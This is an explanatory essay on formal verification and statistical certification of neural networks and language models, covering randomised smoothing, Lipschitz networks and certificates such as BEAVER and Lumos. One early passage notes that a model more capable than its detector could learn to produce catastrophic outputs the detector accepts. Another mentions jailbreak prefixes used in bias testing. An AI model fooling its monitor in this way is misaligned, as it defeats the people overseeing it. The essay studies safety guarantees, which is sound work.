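A proof covers every input in the set specified in its theorem, however likely each one is, but no inputs outside that set. A proof that a network is robust to small pixel changes in a photograph of a truck doesn't cover a photograph of the same truck from another angle, in which most of the pixels may be very different.

A proof also needs a criterion of correctness written as a formula, and nobody can write one for "a helpful answer" or "a summary that doesn't mislead". Sampling needs a criterion too, but people can apply it by reading the sampled answers. Reading ten thousand answers is a lot of work, but the readers don't have to define "misleading" beforehand for every possible text.

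A developer could train a second network to detect catastrophic outputs from the first. This detector is a mathematical function, so the claim that it never classifies the first network's output as catastrophic could be stated as a theorem. ARC notes that a model more capable than its detector could learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts. A proof that the detector never raises an alarm would not rule this out.

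### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an ambitious use of proof, in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a world model. The specification says which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a reply by one of the proposal's authors.

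Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world where the dangers arise. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but their proofs did not cover the landing or even the chance of a faulty transistor. He argues that any guarantee about an AI system in the world would apply only to a simplified and uncertain model of it. The model would also need detailed data about starting conditions that nobody can collect, such as the state of a human body exposed to a new virus.

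The reply accepts that the guarantees are about a model but denies that the model must be exact. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and the limit can hold even though much about the system is unknown. Interval bounds on a network use the same idea. For a virus, the author suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. The check would be deliberately too strict and would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

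Interval bounds on a network are valid because of arithmetic, but a claim that a range contains every temperature a machine can reach depends on measurements and on scientific theories that people have tested in only some conditions. Whether the tested inputs resemble those met in use is therefore now a question about the world model rather than the network. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one such proposal in biology required something like a thousand years of progress.

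Dickson also takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the approach doesn't require this, because a safety specification can include probabilities. For example, a guarantee might be that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. This answers the objection about certainty, but a probability calculated from a world model is only as reliable as the model.

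The reply's other main defence is a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, more cautious controller when they disagree. The verifier may then only need to look a few steps ahead and prove that the cautious controller could still recover. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. However, the monitor can't prevent irreversible harm that happens before anyone notices a deviation.

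Dickson also raises the practical problem that nobody can easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication but concedes that users would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

The two sides are closer on language. The reply's author thinks that safety proofs suit well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable because natural language is so open-ended. The proposal also covers AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and it would contain them and release only outputs that the verifier has checked. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. If these systems would be used only for tasks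 with formal criteria, the commenter asked how much economically valuable work that would leave.

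## Guarantees that combine proofs with samples

A proof of local robustness covers only the slightly altered versions of one photograph, so researchers run the verifier on a sample of photographs and report the share that pass. Many published guarantees combine proof and sampling in this way, and the two parts support different claims.

### Certified accuracy

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, define certified robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way after any change of size ε or less. It is a lower bound on

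P( for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, M(x′) = l ),

where the photograph x and its label l are a random draw from the input distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could move one value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 steps.

In the formula, "for every" covers the altered versions of one photograph, and a proof can establish that part. The probability covers the choice of photograph, and researchers estimate it from a test set.

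*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75. If that figure comes from the full test set of 10,000 images, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 43.3% to 45.3%. The figure is not a worst-case guarantee for the whole network, because an adversary who can choose the starting image as well as the change to it can pick one of the other 56% of images.

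Someone with a new photograph can run the verifier on it. If the proof succeeds, no small change to the photograph alters the network's answer, but the answer may be wrong because the proof doesn't involve the true label. The user's only evidence of correctness is the estimate from the test set, which applies to photographs from the same source.

### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers that reason about a network's layers have trouble with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead build a new classifier out of the old one and prove a guarantee for the new one. It works in three steps:

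1. Take any classifier f and an input x.
2. Make many copies of x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and run f on all of them.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.

Let p_A be the share of votes that the winning class would get from infinitely many copies, and p_B the runner-up's share. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within distance

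R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If we know only p_A, the worst case for p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the vote, it is 0.64.

The vote is an average over noise, but the guarantee covers every nearby input. To see why, we compare x with a second input x + δ. The noisy copies of x and those of x + δ form two overlapping distributions. We know that f returns the winning class on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and we want the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ on which it could return that class.

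The worst f would concentrate its votes for the winning class where the second cloud is thinnest compared with the first. That comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and gives the winning class only on the side away from x + δ. Its share of the second cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same vote share at x does at least as well. A small pocket of wrong answers close to x can't swing the result, because it contains almost none of the cloud.

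The network that fails whenever the scaled sum of 3,072 numbers exceeds 3 has this kind of flat boundary. With noise level 1, its certified radius around the all-zero input is 3, exactly the distance to the boundary. The shift that made this network fail moved every input by about 5.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of that class. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If it is above one half, the program uses it in the formula in place of p_A, and otherwise the program abstains.

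### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Suppose f gives the same answer on every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n copies agree, and the best lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), where α is the error allowance. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, and the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

No image can get a larger radius from that many copies. The limit comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three, at a higher confidence level. Even if every sampled copy gets the same label, a small share of all possible noisy copies could get other labels, and the formula assumes that those copies all lie in the worst place.

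| Certified radius | Noisy copies needed if all agree (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |
| 6σ | about 7 billion |

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that speed, certifying a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours per photograph.

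The ceiling also gives a quick check on published numbers. A summary table by Cohen and colleagues gives 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but the ceiling at that noise level is 1.9, so the noise level in that row was probably 1.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with a noise level of 0.25. That radius is eight times the noise level, and no feasible number of copies could certify it through this formula, so the figure must depend on some further argument.

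A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers correctly classified 67% of unaltered photographs with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues' main result, 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, combines a theorem with two kinds of sampling. The theorem covers every change to a photograph smaller than 0.5, provided the classifier gives the same answer on a large enough share of noisy copies. The program estimates that share from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and certifies a false radius at most 0.1% of the time. The 49% comes from 500 test photographs, which give a 95% interval of about 44.5% to 53.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of test photographs, since the noise sampling should produce at most about 0.5 false certificates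 in 500 on average.

### Certified results in 2026

Smoothing certifies the voting procedure, not the original network, so the protection requires running the network many times for each answer. An alternative is to design a network whose output provably changes slowly as the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. If the winning score leads by a margin m, and K bounds how fast that margin can change, no input change smaller than m/K can change the network's answer.

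Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but usually one that is far too large, for the same reason that multiplying singular values gave weak bounds for Max-of-4. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it, so each of these layers has a constant of exactly 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights. Hu and colleagues' networks have one to two billion, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 rose by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. The certificates hold with certainty and need no noisy copies, but the method can't certify an existing network that wasn't built this way.

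Other gains have been smaller. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains ordinary ReLU networks to be easier to verify, and improves on the best earlier certified accuracy for such networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This gain is smaller than the sampling error on 10,000 test images, so confirming it would require comparing the networks' results image by image. An earlier network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 still does better on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps, the larger of the two standard limits.

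*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its method has lower certified accuracy than methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

### Sampling only what the proof leaves out

The cubic proof for Max-of-4 certifies about 95.3% of sequences one by one. A tester who accepts the proof has no reason to sample those, and can spend every run on the other 4.7%. If u is the uncertified share and q̂ is the error rate in a random sample of uncertified sequences, the estimated accuracy is

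1 − u·q̂.

Gross and colleagues didn't do this. The figures below are calculated from their averages, for a copy with 99.92% accuracy and an average certified set.

| | 3,000 sequences from the whole set | Cubic proof plus 3,000 uncertified sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected | 2.4 | 51 |
| Standard error of the accuracy estimate | 0.052 points | 0.011 points |
| Lower bound at 95% confidence, with a typical number of errors | 99.79% | 99.90% |
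| Lower bound that is certain | none of any use | 95.3% |

All the errors lie in the uncertified part, where about 1.7% of sequences fail. The standard error of q̂ is √(0.017 × 0.983/3,000), or 0.24 percentage points, and multiplying it by u = 0.047 gives 0.011 points. Sampling from the whole set would take about 65,000 sequences to reach the same precision.

Using the proof to prepare for sampling also saves about 60,000 runs of the network. The proof takes as much computation as 512 runs, which brings the whole calculation to about 3,500. To find uncertified sequences, the tester still has to draw about 64,000 sequences at random and discard the certified ones, but this takes only a few table lookups per sequence.

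When errors are uncommon, the proof reduces the variance by a factor of about 1/u, where u is the fraction of sequences it leaves uncertified. The factor is 21 for the cubic proof and 3.4 for the best sub-cubic one, which certifies 70.2%. A vacuous proof doesn't reduce the variance. The bound on rare failures also improves by a factor of about 1/u. With the cubic proof, if 3,000 uncertified sequences produce no errors, the error rate over the whole set is at most about 5 in 100,000. An error-free sample of the same size from the whole set gives a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

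### Certificates over distributions of prompts

For language models, "certificate" often means a confidence bound with no proof about the weights. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. For each draw, the program takes a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, puts the same random prefix in front of each, runs the model on them, and passes the answers to a bias detector. It counts the unbiased results over independent draws and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

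The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreak prompts, or slightly altered versions of a jailbreak's internal representation. The first two need only query access, so they also work on closed models. Even when the prefixes include jailbreaks, Chaudhary and colleagues call their specifications average-case, because nobody has shown that the prefixes are the worst possible.

An earlier version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), rejects smoothing because a smoothed language model takes orders of magnitude more computation per answer than the model people use.

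*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing to certify a defence that detects harmful prompts. A second model cleans up noisy copies of each prompt, and the share still detected as harmful determines how many altered tokens, or what added text, the defence can withstand. The experiments used a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If each certificate independently had a 1% chance of being false, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 was false.

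*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing down prompt distributions. A program draws random pieces of a graph and turns them into prompts. In one example, the nodes are harmful questions, edges connect related questions, and a random path becomes a conversation of several turns. Another example uses driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time, a bound that holds with high statistical confidence. This is enough to reject the model for that use, but a high lower bound would be a weaker reason to accept it, because the real mix of rainy turns may differ from the program's.

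*Lumos* also reports, at 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. This bound does include a proof about each prompt, produced by a verifier that *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes in full.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and BEAVER adds up these probabilities without sampling responses. It keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most probable one, using one run of the model each time. A fixed program, the oracle, checks whether each completed response is acceptable. At any point, the probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and at most 1 minus that of the responses rejected so far.

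Suppose a prompt asks for someone's email address. BEAVER computes that the model answers "No" and stops with probability 0.54, and that it gives the address in a particular wording with probability 0.24. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore certain to be between 0.54 and 0.76. If the user requires at least 0.9, these two responses are enough to prove that the prompt is risky.

Sampling would use much of its budget drawing the same likely responses repeatedly. With the same budget, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier. The tasks covered privacy, insecure code and toxic text, and the models were five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Proving that a prompt is safe is harder. With a threshold of 0.99, finding rejected responses with a total probability just over 1% proves that a prompt is risky, while proving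 it safe requires finding accepted responses that account for 99%. If a model can phrase a long answer in millions of ways, its probability may be spread over too many responses for the verifier to reach that total.

Wadhwa and colleagues run BEAVER on a random sample of prompts and compute a confidence interval for the share of the distribution that is risky. For every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky, at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts per task, a lower bound of 42% means BEAVER proved roughly 140 of them risky. Each proof covers a sampled prompt's whole response distribution, but it relies on an oracle to judge the responses, and some of the oracles are simple text matches or trained classifiers. BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for every next token, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models.

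Guarantees weaken over a conversation because errors can happen at each turn. If a bound guarantees only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and for 50 turns it is 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by sorting the states of a conversation into groups. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each group and of moving safely between groups, then computes the guarantee for the worst sequence of groups.

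*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses test results to select the instructions for a model that screens inputs. It keeps its bounds valid despite this selection by dividing the error allowance among the candidate instructions. It measures risk on malicious inputs and usefulness on benign ones, and selects no candidate if none qualifies. With 20 candidates and a 5% allowance for the risk bounds, a candidate that makes no mistakes on 1,000 malicious inputs gets an upper bound of 0.6% on its risk, compared with 0.3% for a single candidate fixed in advance.

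### Counting the inputs that violate a property

An ordinary verifier determines only whether any input violates a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the problem of counting the violating inputs, and calls their share of all the inputs under consideration the violation rate.

Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any input that violates the rule, then whether it contains any that obeys it. If no input violates the rule, the whole region is safe, and if none obeys it, the whole region is unsafe. If the region contains both kinds, the program halves it and repeats the checks on each half. In their small example with two input variables and a grid of 10,201 points, 8,951 points violate the rule, a rate of 87.7%.

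Counting a network's violating inputs is at least as hard as finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP problem. They build a network from a logical formula so that counting the network's violating inputs also counts the formula's solutions. The exact counting program took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and hadn't finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

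CountingProVe, an approximate method, randomly shrinks the input region until the remaining violations can be counted exactly and quickly. At each step it splits the region in two, trying to put half the violations on each side, and keeps one side chosen by coin toss. Each violating input survives a split with probability 1/2, so it survives s splits with probability 2⁻ˢ. Multiplying the final count by 2ˢ therefore gives the right total on average, however uneven the splits were.

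To get a lower bound, the program also multiplies the result by 2^(−β) for a small β. By Markov's inequality, the reduced estimate exceeds the true rate with probability below 2^(−β). The program repeats the process t times and keeps the smallest estimate, which is too high only if all of them are, so the probability of error is below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this limit is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Running the method on the opposite rule gives an upper bound with the same confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99% the paper gives for the interval.

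The test on five ACAS Xu networks was whether the score for "clear of conflict" is ever the highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The method took about four hours per network and gave intervals for the violation rate that were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide. For one network, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%.

Plain sampling does better here. The violation rate is an average over the region, so 10,000 random inputs would give a 99% interval about one percentage point wide, and running networks this small on that many inputs takes less than a second. The verifier is worth running when violations are too rare for a sample to find, or when users need to know where they are. The exact method divides the region into entirely safe and entirely unsafe parts, so a monitor could block the network's output whenever an input falls in an unsafe part.
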